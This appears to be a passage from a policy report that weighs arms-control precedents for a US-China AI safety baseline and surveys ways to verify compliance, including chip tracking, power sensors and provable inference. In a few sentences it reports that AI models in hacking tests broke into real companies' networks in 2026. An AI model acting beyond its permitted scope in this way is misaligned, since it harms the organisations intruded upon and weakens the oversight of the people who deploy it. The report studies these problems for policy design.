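| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | No tests while talks continued | No | Fallout, and earthquake sensors for larger underground tests | Lasted almost three years, then collapsed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Yes | Fallout, aircraft and satellites | Largely kept, but testing moved underground |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | No dangerous manoeuvres or mock attacks | Yes | The other side's crews were present | Fewer incidents; yearly reviews still held in 2021 |
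| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Yes | Hardly at all | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |
| Nuclear suppliers' guidelines, 1978 | No sensitive exports without safeguards | No | Large contracts were public, small parts were not | Mixed |
| US-China cyber understanding, 2015 | No state-backed theft of trade secrets for commercial gain | No | Investigation of break-ins | Fewer known break-ins, then American findings of renewed theft |

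### Nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, as they began talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Each government announced its own pause and was free to resume testing. All three gained some relief from public anger about radioactive fallout, and each hoped to slow the others' weapons development.

The talks stalled over underground tests, because the earthquake sensors of the time could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government feared that such visits could lead to spying and reveal how much it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Early in 1960 the United States proposed to ban only tests that the planned monitoring system could verify,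 according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*. This ban would have left out underground explosions below seismic magnitude 4.75.

The American commitment to pause nuclear tests expired at the end of 1959. Two days earlier, Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that no satisfactory agreement was in sight after fourteen months of talks. The United States was now free to test but held back for another twenty months. The Soviet Union then resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with almost no warning, and by early November had set off more than 50 explosions, including the largest in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the pause had not stopped preparations for testing. Moscow's stated reasons for resuming included tests by France, which had never joined the pause.

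The 1963 treaty succeeded because it left out underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to check. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear security, explains that the treaty provides for no international verification, so each party relies on its own sensors, aircraft and satellites. Underground tests still sometimes spread debris across borders. In December 1970, some radioactive particles from an American test called Baneberry drifted into Canada. The National Security Archive (2013) describes such leaks from both countries' tests as technical violations, which Washington and Moscow tacitly agreed not to protest about in public.

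The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty sharply reduced fallout but did much less to slow weapons development. It allowed underground tests, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next thirty years. An AI baseline could be limited in a similar way by covering only models that the public can use, since outsiders can test those. The two governments would probably agree on this baseline sooner than on a broader one, but it would give developers a reason to keep more of their strongest models internal.

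### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shouldered each other aside, and aircraft flew simulated attacks on the other side's ships. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes by the American carrier *Essex*, killing everyone on board. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), its main rules require ships to use agreed signals and stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, and forbid simulated attacks. The agreement also provides for notice of dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead, reports of incidents through naval attachés, and a yearly review meeting, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

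The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet, so neither side gave up much by keeping it. Both navies became safer, and Pedrozo thinks the Soviet navy also gained prestige from being treated as an equal. He repeats another writer's figure that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. US-Soviet relations were also improving at the time, which may explain part of the fall. But in 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War, the two navies had no serious incident.

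The yearly review also survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). In April 1980 the United States complained of six violations in eight days around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing Soviet exercises, and two more incidents followed. Naval leaders considered postponing the May review in Moscow, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went, though it declined the customary excursions.

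Three years later John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy, said that when the Americans raised patterns of Soviet harassment at the reviews, "those practices stopped". The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The reviews continued for decades, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports one in May 2021.

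### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but allows work with the same organisms for peaceful or protective purposes. A laboratory growing anthrax for a vaccine can look much like one growing it for a bomb, and the convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining and gained a promise that others would do the same.

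The Soviet government instead expanded its biological weapons programme under civilian cover, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials questioned this explanation in 1980, and a senior scientist from the programme described it after defecting in 1989, but Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

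The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, uses this case in *AI Dialogue with China* to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI without signing anything. It argues that a compliant AI research programme is indistinguishable from one that breaks a treaty, and says the parties that complied with the convention "never saw the defection coming". That is an exaggeration, given the suspicions of 1980, though they did not stop the weapons programme. The United States had also decided to disarm for its own reasons, not because of the treaty. The case is therefore a strong argument against basing defence plans on an unverified promise, but a weaker one against making the promise.

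R Street's other example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty. A ceiling on AI development carries the same danger, because a government that honoured it could fall behind a rival that left. A testing requirement is less risky, because a developer whose rival stopped testing would have lost only the time and money spent on its own tests.

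In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might learn the trade secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. AI developers would have the same objection.

### Nuclear exports in the 1970s

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. By the time the group published its guidelines in 1978, it had grown to 15 countries, including members of both Cold War blocs.

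Each government promised not to export listed reactors, fuel or equipment unless the buyer accepted international safeguards and agreed not to use them to make a nuclear explosive. The governments also promised restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Each told the International Atomic Energy Agency in its own letter that it would follow the guidelines, and they signed no treaty.

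Washington and Moscow both gained from keeping nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands. Each supplier also gained some assurance that a competitor would not make a risky sale it had refused. The nuclear export guidelines had no inspectors of their own, and a shipment of specialised valves was easier to hide than a reactor sale.

The results were mixed. In 1978 France abandoned the sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan, though heavy American pressure probably mattered more than the guidelines. Pakistan then pursued uranium enrichment, buying many of the components from Western companies, including some not on the list. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had also bought equipment with both civilian and military uses. The suppliers extended their controls to such equipment in 1992, fourteen years after their first guidelines. China joined the group in 2004.

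This precedent most closely matches Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Two rivals with little trust in each other cooperated because neither wanted third parties to have the technology. But they had an advantage that AI suppliers lack, because a buyer cannot copy a reactor. Once one developer publishes a model's weights, every other supplier's restraint does much less to limit access.

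### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so a spy agency could still steal fighter aircraft plans for its own armed forces. American companies stood to gain the most. China improved its chances of avoiding sanctions that the Obama administration was reportedly preparing, and Xi got a successful state visit.

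The best-known evidence on what followed comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It examined 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. Of these break-ins, 182 affected American organisations. FireEye's graph shows how many break-ins were active in each month, so one that lasted several months is counted in each of them. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives three of the monthly counts: more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than 5 in May 2016.

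The count fell by about 65 in all, and roughly 30 of that fall came before July 2015, two months before the understanding. There are at least five explanations, and several could be true at once:

- **The understanding worked.** Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its pledge.
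- **American pressure worked.** In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers for commercial espionage, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes the case for crediting such measures. The timing fits well, because the decline began in mid-2014.
- **Exposure made hacking more costly.** From 2013 onwards, security companies published the tools and methods of Chinese groups, which then had to replace some of them.
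- **Xi reorganised the hackers.** He centralised the armed forces' cyber units and cracked down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes.
- **The hackers became harder to detect.** FireEye described the remaining activity as more focused and calculated. Victims can also take months to discover a break-in, so a count for May 2016 published that June was probably too low.

FireEye itself considered the understanding just one of a series of changes that had been under way for years. It noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, but suspected that this might have been meant to avoid bad publicity.

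Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into the networks of companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. In several cases they gathered files, apparently to copy them, but FireEye did not see the files leave. A FireEye analyst said in Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that the company had observed no data theft as such in 2015 and 2016, although FireEye's report mentions data stolen from a semiconductor firm in July 2015. Even a proven theft might not have breached the understanding, which allowed stealing navigation software for a missile programme but not for a commercial manufacturer, since the same software could help either.

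American officials later concluded that China had returned to commercial theft. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative accused China of continuing to support intrusions into American companies. That November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China was well outside the terms of the understanding. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. The trade office was not neutral, because it was making a case for tariffs, but the criminal charges were detailed. The understanding may have contributed to a drop in intrusions for a year or two, and it probably weakened as the trade war removed China's reasons to keep it.

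### What statistical studies have found

A handful of famous cases is not enough to estimate how often agreements work. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure this in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022). Hoffman writes in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. It then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies.

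*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties more effective. Treaties that changed behaviour seemed to do so by spreading norms among governments rather than through slower legal processes.

These results are discouraging for an AI treaty with no consequences for a breach, but they have limits. Most evaluations compare countries that joined a treaty with countries that did not, which is hardly possible for an agreement with only two parties, such as the one on incidents at sea. The comparison can also miss a treaty's influence on non-members. If members cut a harmful practice by 30% and non-members cut it by 25%, the treaty's estimated effect is only five percentage points, even if the non-members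 were following the norm it had set.

The opposite error is to credit a treaty for the behavior of governments that already meant to comply when they joined. Jana von Stein argued in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that this kind of selection explained much of the apparent effect of one set of International Monetary Fund rules. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that countries that had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. An average across treaties on human rights, fishing and weapons is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any single arms control agreement.

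Trade treaties may have succeeded because violations have victims who complain. When one country raises a tariff illegally, exporters in another lose money, notice quickly and press their government to retaliate. Incidents at sea also had an obvious victim. But a developer that skips a safety test may harm nobody for years, so there may be no victim to complain.

### How far AI resembles the earlier cases

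| Case | What carries over to AI | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Rivals can restrict what outsiders are able to observe | Training a model produces no fallout |
| Incidents at sea | Rules of conduct and regular reviews can coexist with competition | The rules covered armed forces, whereas companies build frontier models |
| Biological weapons | Safe and dangerous work can look the same from outside | Biological weapons had no commercial market |
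| Nuclear exports | Rivals can share an interest in keeping a technology from third parties | Nobody can download a reactor |
| Commercial hacking | Private companies can find evidence of a breach | The promise was to refrain from theft, whereas a baseline requires developers to act |

The biggest difference from most of these cases is that private companies develop frontier AI. The suppliers' guidelines are a partial exception, because companies built the equipment while governments decided whether to license its export. Governments could therefore apply the guidelines through a legal power they already had. The US government mostly lacks such a power over model releases. The 2015 wording would be a poor template, because a government that promised only not to "knowingly support" something could deny responsibility for what its hackers did on their own. A safety baseline would need each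 government to make its developers comply, whether or not it knew what they were doing.

Restraint is more expensive when a technology has commercial value. A nuclear test earns no revenue, but a developer that delays a frontier model can lose customers. Knight and Singer (2026) reply in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* that Boeing and Airbus compete hard and still follow shared safety standards. The comparison is useful, but airlines want safe aircraft because crashes kill their passengers. A business that buys a model to write software loses little if the same model helps a criminal elsewhere, so customers will demand that kind of safety less.

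Knight and Singer also point out that American scientists told the Soviet Union about technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This is a better precedent for AI than most arms control, because the Americans were safer if the Soviets used the information, even if the Soviets gave nothing in return. Sharing a method for keeping AI agents inside a test environment would benefit the country that shared it in the same way. However, better safety can also make a rival's systems more useful.

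New technology has exposed a gap in even the most durable agreement, the Incidents at Sea Agreement. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had been a crewed aircraft. That gap took decades to appear, but a rule that names a type of AI model could have a similar one within a year. Rules about conduct, such as not breaking into other people's computers, should therefore last longer than rules about equipment.

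### An Incidents at Sea Agreement for AI

The 1972 agreement is a popular template, mostly for military AI. In a 2021 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested exploring an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for drones and other systems that operate without constant human control. Governments would agree on how such systems should behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult after incidents. They reasoned that outsiders can see what a nearby drone does even though they can't inspect its code.

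Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises another proposal of this kind and its case for acting soon, which is that future military systems are still uncertain enough to be shaped. Horowitz returned to the idea in 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggesting that it could build on existing American and Chinese talks about maritime incidents. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese armed forces, had already cited the 1972 agreement in February 2020 when he called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI. Such measures are limited steps, such as hotlines or data exchanges, meant to make rivals less likely to misread each other.

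CNAS acknowledged that incidents had continued despite the agreements on air and sea encounters that the United States and China signed in 1998 and 2014. It also acknowledged that governments abandon rules that put them at a serious military disadvantage. In the First World War, for example, submarine crews stopped surfacing to warn merchant ships because surfacing exposed them to attack.

Frontier models raise a different problem, since they would stray into computer networks rather than sea lanes. The closest debate is about hacking, and *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace* presents both sides. Alexander Klimburg argues in favour and goes through the 1972 agreement article by article. For example, a ship watching another must not "embarrass" it, which in naval language means forcing it into a risky evasive manoeuvre. Klimburg's equivalent is an intrusion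 so severe that a foreign ministry has to disconnect from the internet, leaving citizens abroad unable to reach it.

Bahney, Reiber and colleagues (2021), in *The Pro and Contra of an Incidents at Sea Agreement for Cyberspace*, argue against adapting the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to cyberspace. They argue that the major powers lack the shared wish to reduce tension that produced the 1972 agreement, and that cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas, because every computer belongs to someone and sits in some country's territory. They also think that two hackers who meet in a network are unlikely to cause accidental damage the way colliding ships do, and that the main dispute between governments is over deliberate attacks.

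The break-ins of 2026 weaken the point about accidents, since AI models entered real companies' systems without any government intending it. The point about territory still holds, but it may make the rules for AI simpler. The navies needed detailed rules about distance and signals because ships have a right to sail close to one another. An AI agent on a test has no right to enter a foreign hospital's network, so a rule could simply forbid it.

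Pedrozo objects that a navy-to-navy agreement between the United States and China would not have covered the civilian agencies that, he writes, carried out most Chinese interference with American ships from 2005 to 2009. In March 2009, two commercial cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels forced the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* to make an emergency stop. Similarly, an AI agreement between only the two armed forces would not have covered any of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. Pedrozo also worries that an agreement would flatter China by treating its navy as an equal, but this matters less for AI because Bessent has already called the two countries AI superpowers.

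Godek and Elmgren instead model their proposed dialogue on the 1998 US-China maritime agreement and would put industry representatives in some of the working groups. That would help with Pedrozo's objection. But Klimburg mentions criticism that a similar US-China military agreement largely failed because it did not spell out common rules. An AI agreement could combine the 1972 and 1998 models by setting a few definite rules and including companies in a yearly review of them.

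One such rule might bar developers from running hacking tests on computers that can reach the public internet. Both governments could accept this without slowing their developers much, and the configuration error behind Anthropic's four intrusions would have been a clear breach. At the yearly meeting, the two sides could then go through each case, as the navies did after the *Harlan County* incidents, and ask what the developer had changed. But as with the 2015 understanding, a breach could easily go unnoticed.

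## How each side could check the other's compliance

Verification is how one party gets evidence that the other is keeping an agreement. People often confuse it with monitoring, transparency and enforcement. A power meter at a data centre illustrates the difference. Monitoring is using the meter to record how much electricity the chips use. Transparency is the operator publishing the readings, and the operator decides which ones to publish. Verification starts when the other side compares the readings with the work the operator declared and judges whether they fit. Enforcement is the response if they don't, such as a ban on selling the operator more chips.

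Companies in either country could publish a great deal about their models without giving the rival government a way to verify it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) borrows a useful rule from nuclear inspections by presuming a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. Without such a rule, a government could hide a violation by turning inspectors away, and the other side would not know whether one had occurred.

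### Which duties an outsider can check

The table ranks the likely duties in a baseline from easiest to hardest to check, assuming that neither government gives the other special access.

| Duty | What the other side can see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | The plan | Easy |
| Keep dangerous abilities out of open-weight models | The weights, which it can test and retrain | Easy, but only after release |
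| Keep safeguards working on a released closed model | The model's answers | Fairly easy |
| Report incidents | Incidents that reach its own networks or become public | Hard |
| Test models before release | The developer's word | Hard |
| Protect unpublished weights | Almost nothing | Very hard |
| Test models used only inside a company | Perhaps not even that the model exists | Very hard |

American and British evaluators could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot offered it to the public. Chinese evaluators would need similar access to American models, so an American developer that does not serve Chinese customers would have to open accounts for the evaluators.

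Outside testing can show what a model does but not whether its developer tested it. If American evaluators found that a newly released Chinese model could help a novice grow a pathogen, they would not know whether the developer had skipped its own test, run it badly or ignored the outcome. Negotiators could avoid this problem by writing the duty as a result, such as "no released model shall give this kind of help". Either side could then check compliance on its own, although a developer that had tested in good faith and missed something would be in breach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, also looks at how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims.

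Outsiders cannot use internal models, so they cannot test whether those models comply, even if the agreement specifies the required result. To check internal models, and to confirm that a company tested a model before release, each government needs evidence from inside the other's companies.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Suppose a Chinese developer declares that it tested a model for help with biological weapons before release, and that the model crossed no threshold. Under the framework of Baker and colleagues, American officials would have to establish that:

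- the test result is genuine
- the model people now use is the one the developer tested
- the developer's known data centres are not running some other, untested model
- no unknown data centre is doing so either.

Undeclared computing is much harder to check than declared computing. A developer can help prove that a result is genuine or that a model is the declared one, but it has no reason to help anyone find a model or data centre it never declared.

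Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months. That covers the training of most frontier models, but not everything a baseline might include. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 4×10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 1,000 chips could train the distilled model from the earlier example (6×10^23 operations) in about 17 days.

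Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect evidence, and Scher and Thiergart discuss many of the same ones. The table combines their assessments with information about the 2026 prototypes.

| Method | How it works | What it reveals | Readiness | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Each government lists its data centres, chips and covered models | Whatever the government chooses to list | Ready | Moderate |
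| Inspections | Visitors count chips and install cameras | Whether the chips match the list | Ready, if governments allow access | High |
| Security features in chips | The chip logs its work or proves its rough location | Which code and model it ran, or where it is | Partly built, but not secure enough against a state | Low if secure |
| Network taps | A device that both sides have vetted records the data passing between chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Pilots on a few racks | High unless the analysis is confidential |
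| Physical sensors | Meters outside the chip measure power or current | The type of work | Laboratory tests | Low |
| Cryptographic proof | Software proves which model gave an answer | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Prototypes | Very low |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or answer questions | Anything the staff know | Ready | Moderate, if the questions are narrow |
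| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and satellites | Possibly hidden sites | Already in use | Outside anyone's agreement |

### Declarations and inspections

Inspections could start almost at once because they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which international inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and set up security cameras to check that the chips stay there. Even the list of sites would make governments uncomfortable. China's list could show how many American chips had reached the country despite export controls, and either list would show the other side's military planners which buildings mattered most.

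Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for, so the operator can keep a register of every job, let inspectors check the entries, and show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 would allow about 5×10^23 operations, a twentieth of the European threshold of 10^25. But the unconfirmed chip-hours at twenty such sites could together reach the threshold in a month. Scher and Thiergart see progress in spreading one training run over many sites as a core difficulty for verification.

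Inspectors can check an entry by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. They would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Records from chips and data centres

Chips can keep some records themselves. Many already have features that let only approved software start, or that protect data while the chip works on it. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering timed messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That might be enough to confirm which country the chip is in, but not which building. The method also depends on a secret key inside the chip, which current chips may not protect well enough against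 a determined government.

Trust in the supplier is another problem, because Beijing has little reason to trust security features designed by an American company, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese chip. Separate devices avoid some of this problem because engineers from both countries can take them apart before installation. They could also be added to chips already in use, although Baker and colleagues think the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware.

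*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. Someone would still have to compare the record with the declared work, and the method does not cover undeclared chips.

Engineers have begun to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with reruns of declared work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the checks, and publishes both failures and successes. This is reassuring because both firms develop verification technology and would otherwise be judging their own work.

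*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether a sensor could detect forbidden training from the electric current drawn by a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or answering prompts. A program that had learned only what the permitted work looked like (idling and answering) flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. Running continuously, the program caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

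That is more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought a state could make it difficult to identify a chip's work from its power use. But if each monitor raises one false alarm every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would have about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the signals somehow. Kimpson also found that the method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss training without any sign of trouble, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording.

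A baseline does not forbid training, so negotiators would use such a sensor more narrowly. It could show that a data centre declared as only running models for users was not also training an undeclared model.

### Proof that a stated model took a stated test

Cryptography offers the most direct evidence of compliance with a testing clause. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but it would no longer match if someone changed them. The evaluators then send their test questions, and the developer returns each answer with a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. After release, the evaluators question the public service and request proofs against the same commitment. If the proofs are valid, the model in use is the one they tested, and the date of the commitment shows whether testing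 or release came first.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that produces proofs of this kind. Anthropic thinks they could help to verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Each proof is expensive, with an overhead of 70–95 times, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported. That rules out proving every answer, but not spot checks. If 1% of answers came from a substitute model, 300 random checks would reveal it with probability

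1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Each proof takes 95 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, so 300 proofs take about as much as 28,500 answers, which is very little for a popular service. The developer must not know in advance which answers the evaluators will pick.

Chinese researchers are working on the same problem. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhejiang University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology company Ant Group, presents a system for proving a language model's answers. Each government could therefore have its own experts write the software that checks the proofs.

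The proofs are harder to produce for safety tests if the developer trained safeguards into the model's weights. Evaluators prefer to test a model with its safeguards off, so the tested and released versions would have different commitments, and the developer would have to prove how the two are related. A proof also cannot show that the questions were good or that the model did not recognise the test. The developer also sees the questions, which matters if they concern biological weapons.

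A secure area inside a chip could keep both the test questions and the model weights private by running only code that both sides had approved. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a state.

All these proofs concern a model in use, which is easier to check than training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into checking models in use, because governments that could check only finished models might have to stop all training to be sure of compliance. This is a serious concern for limits on development, but less so for a testing duty, which depends much less on checking how a developer trained its model.

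### Staff and intelligence agencies

Whistleblowers need no new technology and can report any kind of violation, including one at a hidden site, but it is less clear how well they would work. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, that probability is 87% for a project with 200 informed staff and 18% for one with 20. In a secret project, people's decisions to report are seldom independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and frighten all of them at once.

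In either country, telling a rival government about such a project could also count as spying. An agreement would have to create a narrow, legal way to report, perhaps through a confidential office that accepts reports only about the agreed duties. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might help, but that governments could abuse it.

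Each government can use its own intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres without the other side's agreement. But if it learns of a violation from an informant, it may be unable to show its evidence without exposing that person. It could still act to protect itself, but it would struggle to convince anyone else that the violation had occurred.

### How likely detection has to be

Checks can deter a violation without being certain to find it. Let p be the chance of detection, G what a government gains from a violation that stays hidden, and L what it loses if the other side catches it. The expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is negative when

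p > G / (G + L)

With G = 10 and L = 30, the chance of detection, p, must exceed 0.25 to deter a violation. Suppose a country declares 40 data centres, is hiding a violation at two of them, and inspectors visit 10 at random. The chance that they miss both is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 0.56, so they visit at least one with probability 0.44. That is enough to deter the violation if they always recognise it when they visit. If they recognise it on only half of those visits, the chance of detection drops to about 0.24, which is slightly too low to deter it.

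The required probability depends heavily on the duty. Skipping a biology test saves a developer little, so G might be 1 instead of 10, and p would have to exceed only 0.03. A duty to hold back a profitable model costs the developer far more, so it needs much better checks. L can change too, because an accusation does less damage if the other government can plausibly deny it. If L fell from 30 to 10 in the original example, p would have to exceed 0.5.

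Suppose the violation takes place at a forty-first site that the government never declared. Inspectors choose only from the list of 40, so they have no chance of finding it, and detection depends entirely on other evidence. If intelligence agencies had a 15% chance of discovering the site and a whistleblower independently had a 15% chance of revealing it, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.85², or about 0.28. That is just above the required 0.25, so several weak methods can be useful together.

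### Finding undeclared sites

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing power. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed earlier, a site of that size could train the 3.6×10^25 model in about three and a half months. If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, a site one-sixth as large could train an equally capable model in the same time a year later.

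Public records help with verification, but they are not enough. The research group Epoch AI has identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large ones. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, which is enough to equip a hidden site.

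Tracking chips from the factory is more promising than searching for the buildings that house them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. If both governments could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Beijing might not like a system that starts in factories outside its control, and the system would be weaker if China built its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that chip-making will not stay this concentrated indefinitely.

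### What a check gives away

Providing better evidence usually requires a company or government to reveal something it wants to hide. The data that pass between chips can include the model itself, so an insecure network tap would help a spy steal the weights that another clause of the agreement is meant to protect. Inspectors also learn how a rival builds its data centres. The Soviet government refused inspections of suspected nuclear tests for similar reasons.

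RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the argument that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of the same technical secrets anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. RAND therefore sees less risk in discussing nontechnical subjects, such as how each country manages AI risks. But verification can't avoid technical subjects for long, because each side has to understand a measuring device before it can trust the readings.

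The two governments could limit what checks reveal by verifying a few narrow, agreed claims and keeping everything else private. For example, Amodo would let outsiders check that a data centre is running a model that passed certain tests, while the operator withholds the weights, customer data and test questions. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce such evidence at a meeting in May, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). But a yes-or-no result gives the governments little evidence to use when they disagree, so they might need to settle in advance what extra information an operator must provide after a failed check.

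If monitoring equipment can also switch chips off, whoever controls it could disable a rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Governments could avoid the problem in a first agreement by using devices that only measure.

### Whether a first agreement needs verification

The argument for requiring verification from the start is that a country would be at a disadvantage if it were the only one to comply. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other, but that restraint is rational only if each is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Scher and colleagues likewise make verification a key part of their draft treaty because the parties would not trust each other. The Biological Weapons Convention,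 which had no inspectors, shows the risk of leaving verification out.

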